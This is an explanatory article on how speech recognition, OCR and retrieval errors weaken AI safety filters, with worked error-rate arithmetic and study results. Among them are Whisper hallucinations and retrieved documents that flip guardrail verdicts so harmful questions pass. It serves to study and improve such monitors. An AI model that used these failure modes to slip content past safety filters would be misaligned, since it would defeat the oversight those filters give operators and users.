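# How speech recognition, text recognition and retrieval errors affect AI safety filters

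## What is a chained safety filter, and how are its mistakes counted?

A safety filter is a program that labels content safe or unsafe and can block what it labels unsafe. Research papers often call it a guardrail. It is separate from the main AI model, the chatbot or assistant that people talk to, and may check that model's inputs, outputs, or both. Companies also run such filters on posts and messages between people.

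Many of these filters work on text, but people also speak, post pictures with words on them, and ask questions that a product expands with retrieved documents before any model answers. In each case, another program produces or assembles the text that the filter checks. That program is an upstream component, and the filter together with its upstream components is a chained safety filter. Such chains are in commercial use. For example, OpenAI runs its moderation classifier on transcripts of spoken conversations, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

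### One voice message, step by step

Suppose someone says in a voice message, "Tell him I'll be waiting outside with a knife." The phone's microphone turns the sound into a waveform, a long series of numbers that record the vibration moment by moment. A speech recogniser then converts the waveform into a string of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the usual method, which has two stages. Software first summarises the sound as a list of acoustic features for every ten milliseconds. A neural network then converts this long series of features into a much shorter series of letters or word fragments. The resulting text leaves out the speaker's tone of voice and any background laughter in the recording.

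The text classifier then gives the transcript a score, usually between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more confidence that the text is harmful. Many classifiers give a separate score for each kind of harm. OpenAI's free classifier, documented in its developer guide *Moderation*, returns thirteen scores, including ones for violence, hate, harassment and self-harm. It accepts text and images but not audio, so a developer who wants to check voice messages with it must first transcribe them with a recogniser. Papers call a recogniser followed by a text classifier a cascade. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the traditional way to detect toxic speech.

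To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which content counts as unsafe. Suppose the classifier gives the knife message 0.91 for violence. The filter flags the message if the threshold is 0.5 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.95. In a real example from OpenAI's guide, the classifier gave a single frame from a war film 0.86 for violence, which it flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it did not.

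Developers choose whether their product blocks a flagged message, holds it for a human reviewer or only logs it. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that it keeps upgrading the classifier, so policies that rely on particular scores may need recalibration.

### A picture with words on it, and a question with documents

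The same sentence could also arrive as a picture, such as a photograph of a handwritten note. A text recogniser (often called OCR, for optical character recognition) outputs the words it finds in the image, usually with their positions. The chain can then run as before, with a classifier, score, threshold and decision. Microsoft's Purview Communication Compliance works roughly this way. It extracts the text from images that employees share in Teams chats or by email and then, according to dybe (2024), in *Image Analysis OCR for Data and Content Compliance*, passes that text through a compliance pipeline. Before that, administrators had no view of risky text inside images.

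Some classifiers take the picture itself as well. A Microsoft service for developers has an optional OCR step that reads up to 1,000 characters from the image and drops the rest. The service then analyses the recognised text together with the image and gives a severity level for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A classifier that accepts images may still need an OCR step. OpenAI's classifier checks for hate and harassment only in text, and it gives an image sent without text a score of 0 in those categories. A hateful slogan in a picture would therefore score 0 for hate unless an earlier step had turned it into text.

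The third chain starts from a typed question, so it has no speech or text recognition errors. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever takes the question and returns passages from a collection of documents, and the product adds those passages to the prompt. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) explains how the search commonly works. Software cuts the documents into chunks and represents each chunk as a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have similar vectors. It converts the question to a vector in the same way and picks the chunks whose vectors are closest to it in direction. The main model then answers with those chunks in its prompt.

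A filter in this chain may read the user's question along with several pages of retrieved text written by other people, but it still has to give a single verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) describes the ideal filter as one that gives a question the same label with and without the documents. A filter can fail to do this even when the retriever works correctly.

All three chains are examples of a compound system, a product built from several models and tools, whose behaviour depends on how they are joined. Chen and colleagues trace the term to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group at the University of California. The post argued that better performance increasingly comes from such combinations and less from a single language model. Chen and colleagues write a compound system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the set of language models, *C* the other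 components and *D* the design that connects them. Their definition requires at least one large language model. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses a looser definition that includes any system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, which better fits a speech recogniser feeding a small classifier. Engineers can tune a single neural network from end to end by gradient-based training, which works backwards from each error to every part that contributed to it. The same survey notes that the components of a compound system generally do not allow this.

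### Counting the filter's mistakes

A filter can make two mistakes. It can flag something harmless, a false positive, or let something harmful through, a false negative. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 voice messages, of which 50 are in fact harmful, with its threshold at 0.5:

| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 38 (false positives) |
| Let through | 10 (false negatives) | 912 (true negatives) |
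| Total | 50 | 950 |

Four rates follow from these counts.

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the filter flags: 38 of 950, or 4%.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that it lets through: 10 of 50, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches: 40 of 50, or 80%. Recall and FNR always add up to 100%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 40 of 78, or about 51%.

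Almost half of the flagged messages are harmless, even though the FPR is only 4%, because harmless messages are so much more common than harmful ones. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here. This filter is 95.2% accurate, but a filter that let every message through would be 95% accurate. Google advises against using accuracy for data this imbalanced in its teaching material on these measures.

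Precision also depends on the share of messages that are harmful. If the same filter received 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, with its FPR and FNR unchanged, its precision would rise from 51% to 95%. Precision measured on a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor estimate of precision on a service where harmful messages are rare.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. In an invented example, raising it to 0.8 cuts false positives from 38 to 10 but doubles misses from 10 to 20. Lowering it to 0.2 might cut misses to 3 but raise false positives to 141. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains that raising the threshold tends to reduce both correct and incorrect flags. It also warns against choosing 0.5 just because it looks natural, since one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other.

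Operators tend to run production filters at a small FPR to avoid blocking ordinary traffic, according to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), but some filters perform poorly at that setting. The paper examined one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and found 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, leaving almost no scores in between for a threshold to separate. Held to an FPR of 1%, that filter kept only about a tenth of its recall. Other filters return a label and no score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a filter with a threshold on the probability of "unsafe" that each operator can set.

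A low FPR on its own is therefore weak evidence that a filter works. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, includes the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model with few false alarms, let it through, while two other models flagged it. The statement contains no slur or profanity. The benchmark also shows that a filter can miss harmful content while following its own policy. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety filter whose policy covers four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in a test set that covers more types.

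Studies often report two summary measures. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, and a perfect score is 1.

In the example above, F1 is higher at a threshold of 0.8 (0.67) than at 0.5 (0.63), even though the higher threshold misses twice as many harmful messages. Which threshold is better depends on how serious a miss is, and F1 doesn't take that into account. PR-AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold, so it is useful for comparing classifiers but less useful for predicting how a product with one fixed threshold will perform. It can also show how unevenly a classifier performs across kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports tests from September 2024 in which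 PR-AUC on text was 0.95 for sexual content, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for threatening harassment.

PR-AUC also needs scores, which outside researchers cannot always get. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a large test of guardrails, reports recall, FPR and F1 instead, because commercial filters such as Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail do not expose scores. Even when scores are available, a fair comparison has to account for the threshold. Bell and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each classifier and language, so that precision matched that of a simple list of toxic words, before comparing the results.

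### Counting the recogniser's mistakes

Speech recognisers have a measure of their own, the word error rate (WER). It compares the recogniser's text with a correct transcript and counts the words that the recogniser substituted, dropped or added:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words spoken

If the recogniser turns "Tell him I'll be waiting outside with a knife" into "Tell him I'll be waiting outside with a wife", it gets one word in nine wrong, a word error rate (WER) of 11%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

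Word error rate depends heavily on the recording. Jurafsky and Martin list rates of 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks, 11% for business meetings, and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. These results date from around 2023 and 2024, so current recognisers may do better.

WER counts every word equally. If the recogniser had written "with the knife", the rate would again have been 11%, but the transcript would still have contained the threat. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers generally like the idea of giving more weight to content words, but have found it difficult to agree on a measure that works in every application.

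## How does an upstream error become a wrong safety decision?

When a recogniser writes "wife" instead of "knife", it removes the threat from the text. The classifier may then judge that text correctly and still let the harmful message through. This is the most obvious way an upstream error leads to a wrong decision. There are four others, three of which can occur even when every word in the transcript is right.

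### A deciding word disappears

Some words affect a safety filter's verdict far more than others. The clearest controlled evidence comes from voice assistants, not safety filters. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter*, edited the transcripts of 210 spoken requests and checked whether an assistant still issued the right command. They made one edit at a time, so all altered versions of a request contained the same amount of error. In a request to set the temperature to 22, replacing "the" with "a" doesn't change the command, but replacing "22" with "32" sets the wrong temperature.

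Edits to a negation broke 58 of the 210 commands and accidentally repaired 4, a net loss of 25.7 percentage points. Edits to a number led to a loss of 21.9 points, compared with 2.9 for function words such as "the" and 1.4 for other unimportant words.

A safety filter's decision might depend on a single word, such as a slur or the name of a weapon or target. It can also depend on a negation. If a speech recogniser transcribes "I want to hurt her" as "I won't hurt her", the filter will probably miss the threat. The reverse error could make it flag a reassurance as a threat.

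### A flagged word appears that nobody said

A speech recogniser can cause a false alarm by confusing similar sounds. For example, one turned "craft ideas" into "crap ideas" in a children's video studied in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022).

Recognisers also invent whole passages. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) defines a transcription hallucination as fluent, coherent text that is unrelated in meaning to what the speaker said. In one of its examples, the speaker reads a sentence about a Captain Lake who does not look like a London dandy, and the recogniser outputs a longer passage about somebody called Annabel. That output reads like ordinary text, so a classifier that receives only text has no evidence of the error. An invented passage could cause the filter to flag harmless speech, or to miss a real threat that the passage replaced.

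### The words arrive but the sound does not

"See you after school" can be friendly or menacing, depending on the speaker's tone. Both versions produce the same transcript, so a transcript-based filter must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one.

*From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes missed violations and false alarms in TikTok's moderation of video and live streams. A filter misses a violation when the evidence lies in tone, vocal intensity or background noise. It raises a false alarm when the transcript keeps a risky word without the sound and picture that would have shown the speaker meant no harm.

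Sometimes the harm depends on who is speaking. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) gives as examples sexual content in a child's voice and misinformation in a public figure's cloned voice. It also includes gunfire and screams, which may come with no words. The test set shows that such harms exist but not how common they are, because Kang, Fang and Li deliberately kept unsafe clips that ordinary transcript-only moderation had failed to flag.

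### The transcript looks unlike the classifier's training data

Many text classifiers learn from written text, such as online comments. Speech has a different style, and transcripts may also lack punctuation. A classifier's scores can shift up or down on unfamiliar text, and even a small shift changes the decision if it moves a score across the threshold. Suppose a threatening sentence scores 0.55 as a typed comment and 0.45 as an unpunctuated transcript. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches the comment but misses the transcript, although the words are identical.

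Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues (2021), in *DeToxy*, separated the effect of style from that of recognition errors by giving their classifiers reference transcripts instead of a recogniser's output. A classifier trained on online comments reached an F1 score of 0.801 on toxic speech, while the same type of classifier trained on transcripts of speech reached 0.934. Style may not explain the whole gap, because different people labelled the two training sets and may have had different ideas of what counts as toxic.

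Losing punctuation can by itself make a classifier much less accurate. *Context-aware Neural-based Dialog Act Classification on Automatically Generated Transcriptions* (2019) tested a classifier that sorts utterances into types such as statements and questions. Its accuracy was 84.7% on manual transcripts of meetings, but only 59.2% and 66.1% on the output of two speech recognisers. Retraining it on text without punctuation improved its accuracy on recogniser output by about 10%. Question marks are an unusually strong clue in that task, so losing them may affect a safety filter less.

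The same remedy has worked for a safety filter. Kang and colleagues converted text to synthetic speech, transcribed it with a speech recogniser, and trained their classifier on the results. They report that this raised its accuracy on transcripts from 91.7% to 94.8%.

### Added text changes how the same words are read

When a product adds encyclopaedia passages to a harmful question, the question's wording is unchanged, but the question becomes a small part of a long, mostly factual text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* reports that adding harmless retrieved documents changed the verdict on about 11% of harmful questions, averaged over five filters. On average, in 72% of those changes the filter went from correctly flagging the question to missing it.

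### The arithmetic

To see what recognition errors do to a whole service, divide the harmful items into those whose deciding words reached the filter intact and those whose deciding words the recogniser corrupted. The system's false negative rate is the average of the rates in the two groups, weighted by how common each group is:

system FNR = (share intact × FNR on intact items) + (share corrupted × FNR on corrupted items)

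The false positive rate works the same way, with harmless items in place of harmful ones.

Here is an invented example. A service receives 10,000 voice clips, of which 100 are harmful. On clean text its filter has an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 2%. The recogniser garbles the deciding words in 20% of the harmful clips, and the filter misses 70% of those. It also invents a flagged word in 0.5% of the harmless clips, and the filter flags 80% of those. Then:

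system FNR = (0.80 × 10%) + (0.20 × 70%) = 8% + 14% = 22%

system FPR = (0.995 × 2%) + (0.005 × 80%) = 1.99% + 0.40% ≈ 2.4%

| | Clean text | Recogniser's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful clips caught | 90 | 78 |
| Harmful clips missed | 10 | 22 |
| Harmless clips flagged | 198 | about 237 |
| Precision | about 31% | about 25% |

The filter has not changed, but it now misses more than twice as many harmful clips. The FPR has risen by only 0.4 percentage points, but across 9,900 harmless clips that adds about 39 false alarms. The extra misses and the extra false alarms contribute about equally to the fall in precision, and either alone would have cut it to about 28%.

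Rearranging the formula shows where the damage comes from:

rise in FNR = share corrupted × (FNR on corrupted items − FNR on intact items)

In the example, that is 0.20 × 60 percentage points, or 12 points. A recogniser can do a lot of damage if it garbles deciding words often, or if it garbles them rarely but leaves the filter with no other evidence.

### Why average word error rate is a poor guide

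Word error rate (WER) does not appear in this formula. Suppose that each clip in the example contains 20 words, for a total of 200,000, and that one wrong word is enough to garble a harmful clip or put a flagged word into a harmless one. Then 20 wrong words would garble the harmful clips and about 50 would affect the harmless ones. Those 70 errors amount to a WER of 0.035%. A recogniser with a WER of 8% makes 16,000 errors on the same clips, and its WER would still round to 8% without the 70 that caused the damage. Another recogniser could make just as many errors, all of them in words like "the", and leave the filter's decisions almost unchanged.

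Several experiments support this for tasks other than safety filtering. Wang and colleagues tried to predict which of their edits would make the assistant fail. A predictor using the proportion of wrong words, the type of edit, the length of the request and the test it came from ranked an edit that caused a failure above one that didn't 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding measures of meaning and the role of the altered word raised this to 78%. In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) repaired one group of words at a time in badly distorted transcripts. Repairing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs reduced the WER from about 90% to about 40%. A language model wrote much better summaries from these transcripts than from others with the same WER but a different mix of errors.

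Which words matter depends on the task. Shapira and colleagues found that repairing names generally improved summaries and question answering the most, while repairing verbs helped little. This may not hold for threats, where a verb such as "hurt" or "kill" can be the deciding word.

WER also conceals hallucinations. Frieske and Shi made four recognisers prone to hallucination by pairing some training recordings with the wrong text. One of them had a WER of 7.0% on clear speech, slightly better than the 7.3% of a recogniser trained on correct data. Only one of the four had a noticeably higher WER, at 16.8%.

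*DeToxy* reports a similar result for toxic speech. Ghosh and colleagues put three recognisers, with word error rates (WERs) of 27%, 33% and 43%, in front of the same classifier. The F1 scores were 0.737, 0.744 and 0.724 respectively, so the recogniser with the fewest errors didn't give the best result. At TikTok, Ye and colleagues found that the version of their model with the lower WER was worse at moderation.

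The average also hides errors that cluster in harmful items. For example, a recogniser with a WER of 50% on harmful clips and 5% on harmless ones has an overall WER of only 5.45% if harmful clips are 1% of the total and the same length as the others.

It is uncertain whether errors cluster this way. In one collection of recordings analysed in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), angry speech had a lower WER than neutral speech (22.8% against 36.3%). A likely reason is that more of the neutral utterances were very short, which makes recognition harder. However, *BERSting at the Screams* (2025), which introduces a set of shouted, emotional and distant recordings, says that most recognisers learn from neutral speech and that emotion is a known problem for them. This suggests that they would transcribe angry threats less accurately than ordinary talk.

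Vocabulary may also affect how accurately speech is transcribed. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports word error rates for unsafe dialogue spoken by a synthetic voice. The rates were higher for some categories of harm than for others, but they did not rise steadily with severity.

WER is still useful. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, had synthetic voices with four English accents read out questions, transcribed them with one recogniser, and passed the text to four systems that search documents for the answer. Average WER correlated closely with the loss in answer quality (0.88). This is compatible with the other results because, with one recogniser and similar questions, the mix of errors probably stays about the same, so a higher WER means more of the damaging errors. Even here, most of the damage came from one kind of error. On one of the three question sets, corrupted names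 accounted for 87% to 96% of the cases in which a system answered correctly from clean text but wrongly from the transcript.

*PARSA-Bench* (2026), a test of audio models in Persian, also found that models with a lower WER did better on tasks that depend on words, such as translation. The link was much weaker for tasks that depend on tone. A rise in WER is therefore a good reason to suspect a filter has got worse, but it cannot show how many harmful clips the filter now misses.

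### What the formula leaves out

The worked example applies the clean-text FNR of 10% to the clips that the recogniser left intact. This is correct only if the garbled clips were no harder to classify than the others to begin with. *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* (Rayner, Carter and colleagues) reports that, in a speech translator of the early 1990s, the utterances that the recogniser got wrong were also harder for the next stage, which analysed the grammar and meaning of each sentence. That stage failed on 10.5% of the correctly recognised utterances and on 36.3% of the misrecognised ones, even when it was given correct transcripts of them.

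If the same ratio held in the invented example, the filter would miss only about 6.7% of the intact clips, and the system's FNR would be about 19% instead of 22%. In the translator, too, multiplying the success rates of the separate stages predicted that 53.5% of utterances would fail somewhere, but only 46.2% did. The dependence was just as strong among short utterances, so sentence length did not explain it. Rayner and colleagues thought a more likely explanation was that their components all worked best on the same typical sentences, because they had developed the components on similar data. A modern recogniser and a separately trained safety classifier may have less in common, so the effect could be smaller.

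The formula also counts a clip as intact if its words are transcribed correctly, even if the threat was in the voice. If some of the harm is in the sound, an FNR measured on typed sentences will be too low for the intact group. It can also be wrong because speech and writing differ in style.

A single average also hides differences between speakers. On one of Bao's question sets, the recogniser's WER was 9.4% for the American voice and 14.5% for the Nigerian one. To see how such a gap could affect a filter, suppose that half the harmful clips in the invented example come from speakers whose deciding words the recogniser garbles 10% of the time, and half from speakers whose deciding words it garbles 30% of the time. The overall FNR is still 22%, but it is 16% for the first group and 28% for the second. People who receive threats from speakers in the second group therefore get less protection.

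Finally, the formula assumes that an error passes through the chain once. Some retrieval systems search repeatedly, with a language model writing each new query based on the previous results. If the recogniser gets a name wrong, the first search may return documents about the wrong person, and the next query builds on them. Bao compared a one-pass search with a system that searched repeatedly and used a graph linking related names and documents. When the input changed from clean text to the Nigerian-accented voice, the drop in answer quality was 36% to 67% larger for the repeated-search system, although its answers were still better overall. Bao did not test safety filters, but a filter placed after such a loop could judge a question about one person alongside several pages about another.

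## How often does speech recognition hide harmful speech or invent it?

Researchers have far more direct measurements of how often speech recognisers invent flagged words than of how often they lose harmful ones. Studies of missed harmful speech usually report one score for the recogniser and classifier together, so it is hard to tell which one failed.

### Harmful speech that goes missing

The oldest comparison in English is now mostly of historical interest. *Speech Toxicity Analysis* (Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues, 2021), another version of the DeToxy paper, tested transcript-based and audio-based classifiers on the same recordings. Three people had labelled each utterance after hearing it and reading its transcript, and about a third of the utterances were toxic. The recogniser's WER averaged 28%. A second test focused on harmless utterances containing trigger words, which classifiers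 tend to treat as toxic whatever the context.

| Classifier | F1, ordinary test | F1, trigger-word test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript-based, trained on online comments | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Transcript-based, trained on DeToxy | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Audio-based, best version | 0.76 | 0.57 |

On the ordinary test, the best audio-based classifier scored only slightly higher, although it was trained on less than a tenth as much labelled data as the classifier trained on comments. The gap was much wider on the trigger words, which suggests that the transcript-based classifiers' main weakness was false alarms. The F1 score of 0.54 is hard to reconcile with the 0.934 that the other version of the paper reports for a similarly trained classifier on reference transcripts. None of these F1 scores gives a miss rate.

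*ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a newer Mandarin test built from 52,062 short web clips, about a third of them toxic. A classifier that used only the recogniser's text missed 41% of the toxic clips in the test set. With added features describing the emotion in the voice, it missed 30%. Part of that gain came from flagging more clips of every kind. The reported precision and recall imply that the false positive rate (FPR) rose from a little over a fifth to about a quarter. A version with a third set of features, also taken from the sound, missed 37% but had an FPR of only about 16%.

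These figures probably leave out many of the worst recognition failures. Luo and colleagues started with 770,000 clips and kept almost only those with transcripts that a text classifier had scored above 0.75 for toxicity. If the recogniser had turned a threat into something innocent, this filter would usually have removed the clip before anyone listened to it.

Neither study counts how many slurs, insults or threats the recogniser got wrong. The closest recent evidence is about rare words in general. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026), one recogniser missed 1.5% of the common words in audiobook recordings but 32.9% of the very rare ones. Two other recognisers missed 31.8% and 30.3% of the very rare words. On a second set of recordings, the first recogniser missed 3.2% of common words and 66.7% of very rare ones.

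The paper did not test slurs. Recognisers probably handle common swear words better than these results suggest, but an obscure ethnic slur or a new slang name for a drug may be as rare as the hardest words in the test. Running several recognisers would only partly help, because all three recognisers in the test missed the same 21.6% of the very rare audiobook words.

Speech recognition can also miss quiet speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) sent the same audio to eleven dictation systems and found that some left out a large share of the whispered words that others transcribed. The cause was often a separate speech detector, which many apps run before the recogniser to remove parts of the recording that it classifies as non-speech. For two of the recognisers, this step accounted for much of the result on whispers. A filter behind such an app might receive no text from a whispered threat.

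Recognisers are also often designed to leave out hesitations, repetitions and self-corrections to make the text easier to read, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) explains. *Beyond Word Error Rate* found that clean-up settings in dictation systems recorded the speaker's intended message rather than every word. Users usually want this, but if somebody says "I'll kill him, I mean, I'll call him", a cleaned transcript may contain only "I'll call him".

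A recogniser can also censor its own output. *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models* (2026) describes one that masks hateful words as it transcribes. It masked some harmless words and left some hateful ones visible. A filter would receive a mask in place of the slur, as it would from any service that replaces swear words with asterisks. The filter could treat the mask as a warning sign, but the mask wouldn't show whether the word was a mild swear word or a racial slur. An operator who wants masked captions for viewers would do better to give the filter the unmasked text.

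### Swear words in children's videos

The best-known study of false alarms is *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, by Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar. They collected 7,013 English videos from 24 popular children's channels and obtained transcripts of each from both Google's automatic YouTube captions and Amazon Transcribe. They then searched the transcripts for 1,301 words they considered unsuitable for children.

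The list combines a public collection of over 1,300 offensive words with 76 taboo words that researchers heard children use in an earlier field study. It excludes words for nationalities and religions, and any word that appeared at least five times in the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar films rated suitable for everyone.

The table shows five of the larger channels and the total.

| Channel | Videos | Google transcripts with a listed word | Amazon transcripts with a listed word |
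|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame Street | 2,405 | 432 (18%) | 763 (32%) |
| Ryan's World | 1,437 | 892 (62%) | 1,138 (79%) |
| SimpleCrafts | 736 | 257 (35%) | 333 (45%) |
| Moonbug Kids | 632 | 497 (79%) | 499 (79%) |
| Like Nastya | 224 | 44 (20%) | 76 (34%) |
| All channels | 7,013 | 2,768 (39%) | 3,672 (52%) |

These totals overstate the errors, because some listed words have innocent uses. For example, the list includes "ho", which is also part of Santa Claus's laugh. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also counted only the 16 words that are never suitable for children. Nearly one video in ten had at least one of them in a transcript. Amazon's recogniser produced 813 of these cases across all channels, and Google's produced 57.

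Two people listened to 100 randomly chosen passages in which a transcript contained one of five taboo words, and they heard none of those words. Many of the passages had background music, singing, baby talk, children's voices or people speaking English as a second language. Amazon's service gives each word a confidence score, but the taboo words often scored high, so a filter could not have removed the problem by ignoring low-scoring words.

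Ramesh and colleagues also released 652 short clips whose automatic transcripts contain taboo words that nobody said, 284 from Google's transcripts and 368 from Amazon's. The collection is useful for testing recognisers, but it can't show how often they make such errors because every clip was transcribed wrongly.

They used clips from this set to test a way to correct the errors. They removed the taboo word, listed words with a similar spelling, and had a language model choose the one that best fitted the sentence. Although they tested only errors that a single word could fix, the best model restored the correct word in 25% of the Amazon cases and 28% of the Google cases. It corrected "bitch towel" to "beach towel", but about one in six of its first choices was another taboo word. The correct word was among its top five choices about 40% of the time, so the method might be more useful for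 suggesting words to a human editor.

The study counted words in transcripts, not filter decisions. A filter that blocks every listed word would have flagged thousands of these videos, but a classifier that uses context might ignore "crap" in a craft tutorial. Both recognisers have changed since the study, so its counts don't describe the current services.

### Sentences that nobody said

Most research on transcription hallucinations concerns Whisper, an open recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. It is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version, large-v3.

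Whisper's decoder, the part that produces the text, works much like a language model. It predicts each word from the sound and the words before it. When the recording contains little or no speech, the sound provides almost no information about the next word, and the decoder may continue with whatever text is most likely.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often Whisper invents text when transcribing ordinary interviews. They transcribed 13,140 clips, each about a sentence long, twice during April and May 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because invented text tends to change from one run to the next, they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained extra words, and checked those by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%.

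Thirty-eight percent of the hallucinated transcripts contained something harmful. In one, a speaker described somebody calling the fire department to rescue a man and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a blood-soaked stroller. The harmful cases also included invented names and fake website links, which a filter for violence or hate would probably ignore. The category most likely to set off such a filter covered violence, sexual innuendo and stereotypes. It made up 19% of the hallucinated transcripts, or about 0.27% of all clips.

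The true rate in 2023 may have been higher, since the method missed any hallucination that came out the same way twice. The rate then fell quickly, and when Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced none on those clips, but the test favored them because it used only clips on which Whisper had failed. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a wider comparison of services from the same five companies and OpenAI, also found hallucinations only in Whisper's output, although its transcripts date from October 2023.

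Recordings with no speech are a harder test. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such files, including animal noises, machinery, wind and silence. The correct transcript was always empty, but Whisper produced words or numbers for 40.3% of the files.

Most of this text would not trigger a safety filter. "Thank you" made up a quarter of it and "thanks for watching" another tenth, probably because Whisper learned from video subtitles. But the output also included an obscene threat of violence, which a filter could reasonably flag. Barański and colleagues did not report how often such text appeared, so their 40.3% is not an estimate of a filter's FPR.

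### Why the published rates disagree

Later studies of the same version of Whisper, compared in the table below, give rates between 21% and 100%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) used three standard collections of sounds, and *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) used some of the same ones.

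| Study | Sounds | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | FSD50K, without voices or music | Any text left after Whisper's no-speech check | 21% |
| Barański and colleagues | Mixed, mostly from AudioSet | Words or numbers | 40% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | ESC-50, everyday sounds | Any text left after the no-speech check | 44% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of near-silence | Words | 62% |
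| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | UrbanSound8K, city sounds | Any text left after the no-speech check | 76% |
| Aparin and colleagues | City sounds, background noise and FSD50K | Whisper's own checks accept the clip as speech | 87% |
| Zolkepli | FSD50K, verified as voice-free | Words | 90% |
| Zolkepli | The same clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |

The rate depends on which sounds are tested. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used one definition throughout, but their rate still ranged from 21% to 76%. Clip length also affects the rate. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended the same 200 sounds, Whisper wrote text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty seconds.

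But different sounds can't explain all of the variation, because three of the papers used voice-free clips from FSD50K and reported rates of about 21%, 74% and 90%. Much of this difference probably comes from how they counted. Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and its software can use that estimate to discard the text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala counted only the text that survived this step. Aparin and colleagues ignored the text and counted a clip if either Whisper's estimated probability of speech or its confidence score for the words was high enough. Zolkepli counted every output that contained words. Other settings also differed. For example, Barański and colleagues set Whisper's language to English, while Zolkepli used automatic language detection.

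All these tests use sounds chosen because they contain no speech. Zolkepli looked for similar failures in several collections of more natural recordings, counting clips in which a recogniser either wrote words where a speech detector had found no speech or repeated a fragment at least six times. This happened in 55% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of noisy YouTube recordings, but in 2.9% of clips from meetings and 0.05% of clips from parliamentary speeches. A service that moderates live streams with music and long silences should therefore expect far more invented text than one that checks short voice messages.

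### Repairs that also remove real speech

The simplest fix is to stop non-speech sounds from reaching the recogniser. Barański and colleagues added noises before and after short spoken sentences, which gave Whisper a WER of 105%. Running a good speech detector before Whisper cut the WER to 8%. Deleting repeated fragments and any phrase on a list of common inventions from the transcripts instead cut it to 17%, and using both methods cut it to 6.5%.

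A speech detector can discard quiet speech, as the whispering test showed, so using one to reduce a safety filter's false alarms may make the filter miss harmful speech. Retraining Whisper can have the same effect. Zolkepli tested a version that developers in Malaysia had trained to output nothing for non-speech sounds. It produced text for 17% of the near-silent clips, compared with 62% for the original large-v3. However, it correctly transcribed only 41% of short spoken phrases, down from 70%, and it omitted the speech in 58% of clips with repeated words.

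Zolkepli's solution was to train on both non-speech sounds with empty transcripts and synthetic voices saying the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the near-silent clips and correctly transcribed 83% of the spoken phrases. On a set of noisier, real recordings without voices, it still wrote words for 48%, down from almost all with the original model.

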